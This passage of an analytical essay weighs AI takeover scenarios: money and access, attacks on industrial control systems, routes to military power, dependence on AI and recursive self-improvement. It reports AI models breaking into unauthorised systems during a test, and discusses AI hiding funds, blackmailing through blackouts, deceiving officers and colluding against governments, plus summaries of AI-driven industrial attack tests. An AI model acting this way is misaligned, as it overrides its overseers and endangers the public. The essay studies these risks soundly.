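An AI could also receive money as a gift or steal it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Truth Terminal, an AI-run account on the social network X, which received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. This shows that people will give money to a machine that entertains them. But its creator controlled the money, which better fits Grace's view that an AI's earnings will usually go to its owner. An AI that wanted its own money would have to hide it, perhaps in cryptocurrency, or find a person willing to hold it. Last October's theft from Binance shows that thieves can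 take billions of dollars without entering a building, though the human hackers needed months to prepare.

### Access to other computers

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test gained internet access that nobody had given them and broke into another company's systems. The Associated Press article *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists this among several recent episodes in which AI appeared to evade human instructions. Critics in the industry blame many of these episodes on the companies' poor security. Others fear that AI agents could break away and pursue their own aims.

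The models acquired power by the definitions used here, because they reached systems nobody had authorised them to use. The Binance hackers were human, so their theft did not show whether an AI could take access in the same way. After July, it is hard to argue that all of an AI system's power comes from permission.

The critics still have a point. A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities should expect it to look for a way out, and better barriers might have held. But poor security doesn't fully explain the July break-in, which needed both a flaw and a model able to exploit it. A much weaker model in the same test would probably not have got out. Every large organisation has some flaws in its software, so the frequency of such incidents will depend on whether engineers repair flaws faster than new models learn to find them. If the critics are right, incidents should become rarer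 as companies learn from them. The case for acquired power becomes much stronger if they continue as models improve, despite serious efforts to stop them.

The incident is weaker evidence about motives, because a model may take access that helps with its task without planning to gain power over anyone. A break-in also does not show that an AI could keep what it took. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI must hold on to one gain after another while people try to take them back.

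Many of the barriers meant to contain AI depend on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and lets a computer check who is giving it orders. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026 reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected, and both companies plan to switch to them by the middle of 2027.

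Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI cannot remove external limits by improving its own design. That is true of clinical trials, but cryptography is an external limit that depends on mathematics, and an AI with enough mathematical skill might break it without gaining any new connections. A bank's encryption could then fail even though the bank had changed nothing and granted nobody access.

So far, though, the discovery has mostly increased the power of people. The companies told the American government before the public and kept the methods to themselves, as the owners of the imaginary theorem prover might have done with a proof that broke a cipher. Turning a theoretical weakness into a practical attack also often takes much more work. Replacements for the old algorithms already exist, but installing them everywhere will take much longer than finding the weakness did, because people have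 to update a vast number of systems.

### New technology

An AI that invented something far beyond existing technology might no longer need much help from people. The usual objection is that inventing requires more than thinking. Grace gives the example of the Manhattan Project, in which about a hundred thousand people worked for several years to build the atomic bomb. The project employed John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, and still needed all those people and years. Anyone who expects a machine slightly smarter than a human to produce new superweapons is expecting one mind to match the output of a whole society, and so overestimates the machine by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

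Running many copies could make up that factor. A hundred thousand people working for three years do 300,000 years of work. A million copies of a model thinking ten times as fast as a person, which is within the range Amodei expects, would do that much thinking in about 11 days. But most of the people on the Manhattan Project were building and running the plants that enriched uranium and produced plutonium, which thinking alone could not have done.

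Experiments are more complicated, because intelligence can reduce the number needed. Suppose an invention takes 20 rounds of experiment, each with two months of planning and one month of waiting for results. Human researchers would need five years. An AI that planned instantly but chose the same experiments would still need 20 months. If it chose better experiments and needed only five rounds, it would finish in five months. How far a superintelligence could reduce the number of rounds is mostly unknown and probably varies widely between fields. Simulation can replace many experiments when scientists understand the underlying physics well, but far fewer when the subject is a living human body.

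Even Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology and a critic of the takeover argument, expects AI to overcome many apparent bottlenecks. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that it will split large jobs into parts suited to machines, replace whole processes instead of improving them piece by piece, and bypass organisations that are too slow to change. This suggests the delays could be shorter, but people would presumably be running most of these projects. An AI working against everyone's wishes would have to order equipment and materials without attracting attention. This would be harder for a larger factory, so the AI might have to choose between working quickly and staying hidden.

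### Drexler's objection

All these routes require a system whose goals lead it to use them. Drexler accepts that a system which persistently pursued an unbounded goal would have reason to gather resources, protect itself and perhaps get around its constraints, but he denies that high capability makes a system pursue goals this way. Animals have a drive to survive because evolution removed those without one, whereas developers train models to perform tasks, which don't include the model's own survival. In his view, power-seeking depends on how people design systems and what tasks they set.

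Drexler's alternative resembles how institutions carry out large projects. Several AI models propose competing plans and criticise one another's. People choose among the plans, specialised systems carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets, and other systems monitor the results. A system whose only job is to finish a task on time and within budget has a reason to use fewer resources. He thinks this can work even if every component is superintelligent, because nobody has to trust any single one and their opposing roles should make it hard for them to conspire.

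The objection refutes the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine must seek power. Grace makes a compatible economic argument that most customers would prefer a system that reliably does its job to one that pursues a goal by any means it can find. The AI economy might then consist mostly of systems that make shops profitable or direct traffic without trying to take over anything.

But even if people can build safe systems, they may not build only those. Grace also gives reasons to expect goal-directed AI. People will pay for a system that can work out for itself how to achieve a goal, because this saves them from planning each step. Training may also produce goals that the developer didn't intend. Drexler himself lists deceptive AI and systems that exploit flaws in their instructions among the real risks, though he regards them as problems of engineering and governance.

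Drexler's design also relies on limited tasks staying limited. In July, OpenAI's models were taking a test, which is a very limited task, and they still ended up inside another company's systems. Drexler could fairly answer that the test lacked the independent monitors and tightly restricted resources he recommends. That answer supports his view of what safe AI would look like, but it also means that one of the world's leading AI companies was not yet building AI that way.

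## Control of critical infrastructure and armed force

An AI that escaped its restrictions would still have to turn a computer break-in into control of something physical. The most obvious targets are armed forces and critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as electricity, water, communications and finance whose failure would endanger a society. If power comes from how a model is deployed, a more capable model doesn't automatically control any of these.

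Taking over a waterworks or a tank battalion involves five steps. An AI has to reach the system, get into a position to issue commands, get machines or people to obey them, cause the physical effect it wants, and keep control when humans respond. The grid copy of the model needs no skill for the first two steps, because its operators have connected it to the breakers and permitted it to issue commands. The isolated copy would have to manage all five steps by itself.

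### How industrial equipment differs from an office network

Operational technology is the equipment that runs physical processes. Much of it depends on programmable logic controllers, or PLCs. AFCEA, an American defence electronics association, describes these as specialised industrial computers that use sensor data to operate things like electrical breakers and gas valves.

Restarting a computer at a waterworks to fix or update it might stop the pumps. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that many operators are short of staff and money, and that even testing or upgrading their systems can interrupt essential services. Known weaknesses can therefore remain unfixed for a long time. Industrial systems also cope badly with unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack might disrupt them. This fragility helps an attacker who wants to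 cause damage but hinders one who wants to run the plant.

Industrial plants also have protections that offices lack. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and no program can stop it with a command, however intelligent the program is. Staff can turn valves by hand, unplug the network cable, or drive to a substation and close a breaker. But a program might deceive the staff if they rely on a screen that it controls.

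Attackers also need to know how a plant works. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats the lack of this knowledge as the main barrier between breaking into a plant and wrecking it. An intruder at a chemical works may see hundreds of valves without knowing which ones matter. This is a limit on capability rather than access, so better models could remove it. The security company Kaspersky thinks industrial firms are already taking engineering problems to public AI models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that accumulates there.

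### Simulated and real attacks

Models have become much better at simulated attacks on industrial systems in 2026. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed a simulation called Cooling Tower, according to The Decoder. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a newer version was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI cautioned that the results don't show how models would perform against defended systems.

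The consulting firm Booz Allen came closer to testing the whole sequence, in an isolated laboratory with real industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when something blocked them. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) confirms that they also moved physical equipment. This is strong evidence that current models can turn an initial breach into a physical effect, at least in a laboratory, but much weaker evidence that they could keep control of a working plant while its engineers tried to retake it.

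The security company Frenos tested only planning. It gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out how to achieve specific objectives. Three of the models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, Sabin reports. Three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%, below the 36.2% achieved by the best foreign model with downloadable weights. General ability therefore seems to be a poor guide to this skill. Frenos used a fairly simple setup, so the models might plan better with more sophisticated tools, but even a good plan might fail in a real plant.

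Researchers at Forescout, another security company, used Claude to adapt an existing attack from one model of industrial controller to another. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reports that the process took hours and ended by making the controller unusable. The attack caused damage without giving control, which might satisfy a saboteur but would not help an AI that wanted to operate the machinery.

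Outside the laboratory, industrial equipment is often easier to reach than it should be. The monitoring company Censys found that the number of industrial devices exposed to the internet is still growing. Geller (2026) notes in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* that warnings and hacking campaigns have made little difference. Since at least March 2026, a group that American agencies believe is linked to Iran has attacked controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. According to Help Net Security, the group didn't need a software flaw because the controllers accepted its connections. It copied files from the devices and altered the data on operators' displays.

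The altered displays weaken a human safeguard, because an engineer who can shut a valve by hand will do so only if something seems wrong. If an attacker controls the readings, the plant needs an independent gauge or someone to inspect the equipment in person.

### Disruption and lasting control

Stix and colleagues grade losses of control by severity, meaning how many people are affected and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while a "strict" one is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. A few hours without electricity in one town would be a deviation. A national blackout lasting weeks could be a bounded loss. People would probably die in it, but engineers could still rebuild the grid.

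The tests are mostly evidence about how severe a disruption could be. They make it hard to argue that a capable model needs official permission to cause one, and OpenAI's July incident had already shown that models can reach computers nobody authorised them to use. Sustaining a disruption is harder, because people can disconnect equipment, replace it and run some of it by hand. An AI would also have reason to avoid a long blackout, since the datacenters it runs on need electricity.

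Repeated disruption could still give an AI control through blackmail. An AI able to black out a country at will could demand money or more computers, and its victims might comply rather than wait for the next attack. It would have to stay hidden or out of reach while they searched for it and repaired the weaknesses it had used. So the claim that capability doesn't automatically bring control is fairly sound for lasting control of infrastructure, but capability alone may be enough for sabotage.

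### What operators have connected to AI

An operator that connects AI to its controls removes the first two steps for that system. There is little public evidence about how many operators have done this. *AI Driven Cybersecurity Framework* (2026), from the American national laboratory Sandia, describes one example, in which AI looks for signs of an attack at a facility that reproduces the conditions in a sodium-cooled nuclear reactor. The facility's test vessels reach 1,200°F (about 650°C), and its control network is separate from its office network.

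AI that only detects anomalies can read a plant's sensors but has no authority over its pumps. It may still affect them, because engineers might shut down a healthy plant after a false alarm, or ignore a real problem because the AI raised no alarm. If the AI is usually right, they may also stop practising the manual work they would need if it failed. The plant would then have less human protection, even though nobody had given the AI new permissions.

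Official guidance covers AI used by both operators and attackers. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partners in other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology. The principles advise operators to have people oversee the AI and to install failsafes so that an AI failure doesn't disrupt critical operations. *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that CISA, the National Security Agency and others issued technical advice in August 2026 on hackers who were using AI against Siemens controllers. The exposed controllers suggest that many operators don't follow such advice.

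### Steckler's three routes to hard power

An AI that controlled the electricity grid would still not control the army. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that the gap between controlling infrastructure and controlling armed force is much wider than people in AI safety usually assume. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who now works at the research organisation GovAI, takes the recent escapes and break-ins seriously but doubts that they are the first stage of a military takeover.

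For a takeover to happen, he says, an AI would have to want it, be physically able to defeat or deter armed forces, and face humans careless enough to give it the power to do so. It would then have three routes, which it could combine:

- **Take the arsenal.** The AI seizes existing weapons. In the usual story, these are drones and other systems that the military has already handed over to AI.
- **Build an arsenal.** It makes its own weapons in automated factories, or persuades enough people to make them.
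- **Persuade forces to stand down.** It threatens, extorts or cajoles leaders into giving the order, and the troops comply. It might also control something so dangerous, such as the nuclear arsenal, that resistance seems too risky.

Steckler's main evidence against the first route is the size and age of the American armed forces. They have over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. Their equipment includes millions of small arms, tens of thousands of vehicles, thousands of tanks, heavy guns and combat aircraft, and hundreds of warships. Most of it is physically guarded, needs human operators and has no internet connection. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of equipment, including attack helicopters and drones. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet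 and the power grid.

An AI could seize this arsenal only after the military had replaced much of it with machines that mostly don't exist yet. Today's "AI-enabled" drones depend largely on pilots, and somebody has to switch on the small ones and load the larger ones onto catapults. Armed forces also replace equipment slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made horses obsolete in combat. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, in its nuclear command system until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 and was still flying it decades later.

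Steckler grants that a superintelligence might overcome any single obstacle, but he argues that many unlikely things would all have to happen, which he calls "compounding unlikelihood". He adds that they would take a long time, during which the world would grow more alert to the danger. He would rather safety advocates concentrate on poorly controlled military AI, partly because many of the same remedies would reduce the more extreme risks, and partly because generals and legislators are more likely to listen.

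His evidence is strong against the idea that a superintelligence could take over the army just by logging in to its systems. It is less decisive against an AI that works through people. A tank with no internet connection still has a crew that follows orders received by radio or through headquarters. An AI that could forge those orders, or that officers trusted to draft them, would not need to operate the tank. Soldiers can check orders, but some of the checks rely on cryptography, which is harder to take for granted after the companies' December statement. Even so, a deception would be difficult to keep up across 750 bases, because people could telephone one another.

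### Why armed forces adopt AI slowly

Steckler (2026) had already examined the obstacles in more detail for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* uses autonomous drones as a case study and draws on interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers. Steckler describes eight barriers and asks which of them would survive a total war with a rival such as China. The study supports his essay with more evidence, but it isn't an independent opinion because he wrote both.

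| Barrier | Example | Effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Leading object-detection models perform about 30% worse on hardware that drones can carry | More money and talent, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Culture | The Army paired Apache helicopters with an ageing drone for about a decade, though units had begun leaving the drones behind | Resistance at first, then change |
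| Bureaucracy | A programme to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years had delivered only hundreds by its deadline | Much faster procedures |
| Politics | Congressional committees repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring a surveillance drone | Most opposition would disappear early |
| Industry | American drone makers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | More production, but missing components could still take years |
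| Testing | An unmanned helicopter first flew in 2013, and the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019 | Shorter tests, with some minimum standard |
| Integration | In 2024, a warship captain postponed an AI software update during fighting with the Houthis | Still complex, however urgent |
| Oversight | Pilots have waited from five minutes to an hour for clearance to engage a target | Some faster approvals, but people would still authorise force in the near term |

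An AI that tried to build its own arsenal would also face the industrial barrier, because it would need batteries, motors and chips from the same supply chains. Ukraine, which deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day, still depends on Chinese parts after years of trying to do without them. But the study also describes SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, which took its low-cost attack drone from a $30 million contract to combat in less than a year. A small organisation can evidently develop an effective weapon quickly, though it is unclear how many SpektreWorks can make.

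Software spreads much faster than drones. The American military's Maven system helps to find targets, and an official quoted in the study said that image recognition had raised the number of targets it could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. The figure rose to 5,000 after the military added Claude. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. This speed gave AI a large part in determining what people look at before they attack, though Steckler points out that it brought neither strategic success nor a new way of fighting.

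Checking 5,000 targets a day for ten minutes each would take more than 800 hours of work. The military could assign about seventy people on twelve-hour shifts, or let each person check less carefully. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but leaves room to argue about what is appropriate. An officer who approves nearly everything the system recommends still has the authority on paper, but in practice the system has gained a good deal of influence, even though it controls no weapons.

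Some barriers are also easier to remove than a list of eight suggests. In May 2025, the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%, which Steckler considers a mistake. War on the Rocks reports that over 18 months the department has removed obstacles to AI adoption that weren't required by law, but argues that adoption will remain confined to a few offices unless the department builds up its policies, workforce and infrastructure. Prominent people are pushing for wider adoption, including Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, who compared machines with human operators in July and concluded "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, *‘Let the AI do it’*, 2026).

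### Cotra on dependence

A military might also hand over control because it saw no safe alternative. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations*, compares this to the police, who need cars because criminals have them. Developers already rely on AI to find and repair software flaws as fast as other AI discovers them. Auditors may need AI to detect AI-driven fraud, and the police may need drones to stop murders by drone. Eventually each country's military would depend entirely on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries.

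Cotra warns that developers are likely to train these systems in broadly similar ways, which could give every system a reason to undermine human control. The AIs running the American and Chinese militaries might then cooperate against both governments, even if the two AIs had different goals.

The other danger remains even if every system does what its developer wants. The leading AI companies are now within a few months of one another. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of that size could grow until no other company's models offered any protection against the leader's. Governments would then have to rely on the leader's model, such as Claude, to defend them against that same model. If the company had trained it to be loyal to the chief executive, the copies working for the government would secretly serve that executive. The company could also keep its best model to itself and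 use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

She considers keeping several companies similarly capable, but a close race leaves each less time for safety. She is more interested in two rules, and an independent body would have to verify that companies followed them. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The first rule would make a secret advantage harder to keep, but it would put dangerous abilities on the market sooner. The second depends on being able to tell what a model is really loyal to, which researchers can't yet do reliably.

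Cotra and Steckler disagree more about whether dependence on AI will come soon than about what it would mean. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a few months, the army will still have roughly the equipment it has now, with few autonomous weapons to seize. The AI would have to build its own weapons or work through people, though it would probably have a large advantage in skill. In a twenty-year takeoff, the skill gap would open more slowly, but armed forces would have time to replace their equipment and forget how to fight without AI. Steckler's examples of slow change are therefore more reassuring about a fast takeoff than about a slow one, at least as far as existing weapons are concerned.

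Cotra's argument also doesn't require a military to give AI direct command of its weapons. Governments could come to depend on one company for repairing software, detecting fraud and choosing targets, all of which can change faster than a fleet of aircraft. But a government can depend on a supplier without obeying it. Fuel companies don't command the armies that depend on them, because governments can seize their depots or buy from another company. Cotra's argument is strongest where the government has no other supplier and couldn't run the system itself after seizing it.

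### The arithmetic of compounding unlikelihood

Steckler's phrase "compounding unlikelihood" describes the multiplication of probabilities. As in the earlier five-step example, a takeover that needs five independent steps, each as likely as not to succeed, has only about a 3% chance overall. But an AI may have several routes and need only one of them. With three independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is

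1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Steckler's argument emphasises the steps a takeover would require, while those who fear a takeover emphasise the different ways an AI could achieve it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that classic accounts of the risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and in many ways. If that assumption is wrong, an AI has a harder choice about whether to try, because it might fail and lose what it had.

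Neither calculation is safe if the probabilities share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance of a major war that makes armed forces hand over control hastily. With the war, each of the five steps has a 90% chance, and without it 10%. Every step still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance of completing all five is now

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

which is about ten times the earlier figure. The result depends mostly on how likely the shared cause is. If the chance of such a war is only 5%, the chance of completing all five steps falls back to about 3%.

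With alternative routes, a shared cause instead lowers the chance that at least one works. Suppose there are three routes and all of them require the AI to stay hidden, which it manages 20% of the time. If it does, each route has an independent 50% chance of working. Overall, each route has a 10% chance, and the chance that at least one works is 17.5%, compared with 27% if the routes were fully independent. If the routes always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 10%, the same as for a single route.

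Success at one step can also make the next one harder. If people notice and respond, the chances of success at each step might fall from 50% to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the chance of completing all five would be about 0.1%. Steckler expects the world to grow more alert in this way. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI instead uses each gain to hide better and achieve the next.

War is a realistic example of a shared cause, because Steckler's study finds that a total war would weaken most of the eight barriers at once. Smaller wars could have a similar effect. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that a weak state in a long conflict might use AI to replace missing officers and officials, giving the AI more information and autonomy than it would otherwise get. The risk could be much smaller, or even fall, they add, if the AI only assisted people who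 kept effective oversight. They also warn that models of this kind can understate a risk when several paths reinforce one another, and count it more than once when the paths have a common cause. They decline to multiply probabilities for loss of control because the mechanisms are still too speculative.

Very high capability would be another shared cause. An AI good enough to deceive one general could probably deceive others, and it might also be better at hacking and designing weapons. But intelligence alone couldn't produce a million batteries, so the industrial steps would remain partly separate. Treating Steckler's obstacles as independent therefore probably underestimates the chance of a takeover, especially by routes that rely on deceiving people rather than manufacturing weapons.

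## AI used inside the laboratory to build better AI

An AI company can put a new model to work on its own research the day training ends, whereas armed forces can take decades to replace their equipment. Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model, is the hardest case for the claim that deployment gives people time to decide what AI may do. The stages from invention to diffusion normally involve many organisations, but in a laboratory a single company invents the method, builds the tool and adopts it. The company controls the computers, wrote the code that the model will change, and employs everyone whose approval is required. It has few customers or regulators to wait for and no old institutions to reorganise.

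AI also lets a laboratory expand its workforce without hiring people. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a few years, and that nearly all of it will be AI.

In the notation used earlier, dA/dC is large here because the developer deliberately gives more research to models that are better at it. The developer grants this power, and power over code and computers is far from control of a power grid or an army. But if the loop raises capability quickly, everyone outside the company has less time to decide what the next model may do.

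Outsiders may not know when a laboratory is using AI to build better AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI researchers' spending on AI had jumped in the summer, and guessed that they had begun using a model the company had not yet released. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to publish. An intelligence explosion might therefore be hard to detect, or to rule out, in advance.

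### Does each improvement make the next one easier?

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. In a simple model, S is the quality of a laboratory's AI software, C is all the research effort it has accumulated so far, and r is the return on that effort:

S = C^r

Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of computers stays fixed. Better software gets more research out of the same computers, so effort grows in proportion to S, where k is a constant:

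dC/dt = k·S = k·C^r

To double S, the laboratory has to multiply C by 2^(1/r). The time this takes is proportional to C/C^r, or C^(1−r), where C is the effort accumulated at the start of the doubling. C is 2^(1/r) times larger at the start of each doubling than at the start of the one before, so

Time for one doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^((1−r)/r)

| r | Each doubling, compared with the previous one | Ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
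|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Takes about 11% less time | About 3 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 5 years |
| 0.7 | Takes about 35% more time | About 27 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that steady growth would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, and in this model only r = 1 produces it. But when r is close to 1, growth speeds up or slows down gradually. At r = 1.2, the laboratory needs six doublings to halve the time it takes to double its software.

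At r = 1.2, the model implies infinitely many doublings in about four and a half years. That is impossible, so something the model leaves out must eventually stop the growth. One possibility is a limit on how much intelligence any software can get from a given computer.

Nobody knows r precisely. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, used values from 0.4 to 3.6 in a 2025 model of self-improvement, with a central estimate of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes about 40% less time. The range is hard to narrow using past progress, because laboratories hired more researchers and bought more computers at the same time, and either could explain the improvement.

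### Ideas and experiments

The usual objection to this model is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* includes a guess that AI able to fully automate AI research might speed up software progress tenfold. The talk lists expensive experiments, diminishing returns and the need to retrain models from scratch as possible bottlenecks, but treats none as decisive.

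Well-informed people disagree about how much this matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares guesses about how much faster a laboratory's staff would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Redwood guesses about five times. Anthropic estimated that it would take about ten times the speedup it had observed so far, or roughly forty times by Redwood's reckoning.

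These guesses can be put into the model. If progress depends on the speed of labour raised to a power a, with computing fixed, then 5^a = 2 gives a = 0.43, and 40^a = 2 gives a = 0.19. Research effort now grows with S^a instead of S, so doublings get shorter only if

a × r > 1

r would have to exceed 2.3 on Redwood's guess, near the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, and 5.3 on Anthropic's, far above it. These thresholds are probably too high, because better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. Some estimates of r may also already include the effect of scarce computing, in which case this calculation counts it twice.

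Laboratories also keep buying more computers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory whose computing power doubles every six months and whose research speed grows with the square root of the computing it devotes to research. In this model, the extra chips alone double research speed every year. AI research could therefore accelerate for some time even if the software loop would have died out without new hardware.

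Better judgment could also let developers achieve more with the same computing power, because the number of experiments an invention needs depends partly on who chooses them. Narayanan reports that his team found limitations in the creativity and judgment of AI agents doing open-ended research, but he allows that developers could overcome these soon.

If AI became much better than the best human researchers at choosing experiments, the shortage of chips would matter less. But an AI that ran a research programme would also have to choose which problems to work on, and it might not find out for months whether it had chosen well.

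### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic has published more than most AI developers about automating its own work. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports how often Claude Code, the company's programming agent, could solve different kinds of problems.

| Kind of problem | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 80% | About 90% |
| Routine | 65% | 90% |
| Substantial | Under 40% | Over 80% |
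| Open-ended | Under 20% | 76% |

Most of the improvement was on the harder problems. Anthropic considered three futures: AI stays below the best human engineers, AI keeps accelerating the work while people control the research, or AI becomes able to improve itself. It thought the second was the most likely. In *When AI builds itself*, the company said that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

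In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that laboratories regularly publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). None of the work was at level 5, the highest level of automation.

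Claude could solve 76% of open-ended coding problems in May but led only 26% of the work four months later. The two figures measure different things, and research involves much besides coding, so a lack of ability may explain much of the gap. But the gap is also consistent with people handing over authority more slowly than models gain ability, even at a company with strong reasons to move quickly.

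The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

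METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report on the risks of automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement on 5 November, almost four months after the date the assessment covered. That is a long delay if progress has doubled in speed, and most other AI companies are less open than Anthropic.

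### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on this loop. It uses three milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** a company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without any AI.
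- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Gan reports the group's estimate that getting from the first of these to the last would take 18 months at full speed. That would be a takeoff in capability, but the same 18 months might show little progress on Cotra's measure, which counts advances in physical technology.

METR's assessment led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to shorten their timelines considerably in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Now everyone in the group thinks it will probably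 arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

They used several methods, which mostly gave similar dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match the current 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
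| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between the methods means less than it seems to, because they share much of their evidence. Several rely on figures from one company, and the largest influence on the forecast was a METR estimate that could reasonably have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A model that has just been badly wrong is also an awkward basis for a bolder prediction. Lifland and colleagues discuss possible reasons for the error but reach no firm conclusion.

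Still, a 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress is large. If Redwood's guess about labour is right, achieving it would require researchers to work more than three times as fast as before. Patel, who argued in May that intelligence and power are different things, has since come to expect faster progress. Earlier this year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

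### Narayanan's reply

When Anthropic published its automation levels in September, some people took them as a sign that an intelligence explosion was near. Narayanan replied that they were confusing a series of different things:

task delegation ≠ task automation ≠ process automation ≠ faster progress ≠ recursive self-improvement ≠ intelligence explosion

A researcher who delegates an experiment may still have to check it, in which case the task isn't fully automated. A laboratory could automate every task it can describe and still need people to decide which tasks to do and how the results fit together. An automated process might run more experiments without producing better models. People using good tools can make faster progress without any AI improving itself. A self-improvement loop with r = 0.7 would slow down instead of exploding.

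Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected an explosion of output once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need human engineers. They release software somewhat faster, though it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects research to go the same way, with people doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

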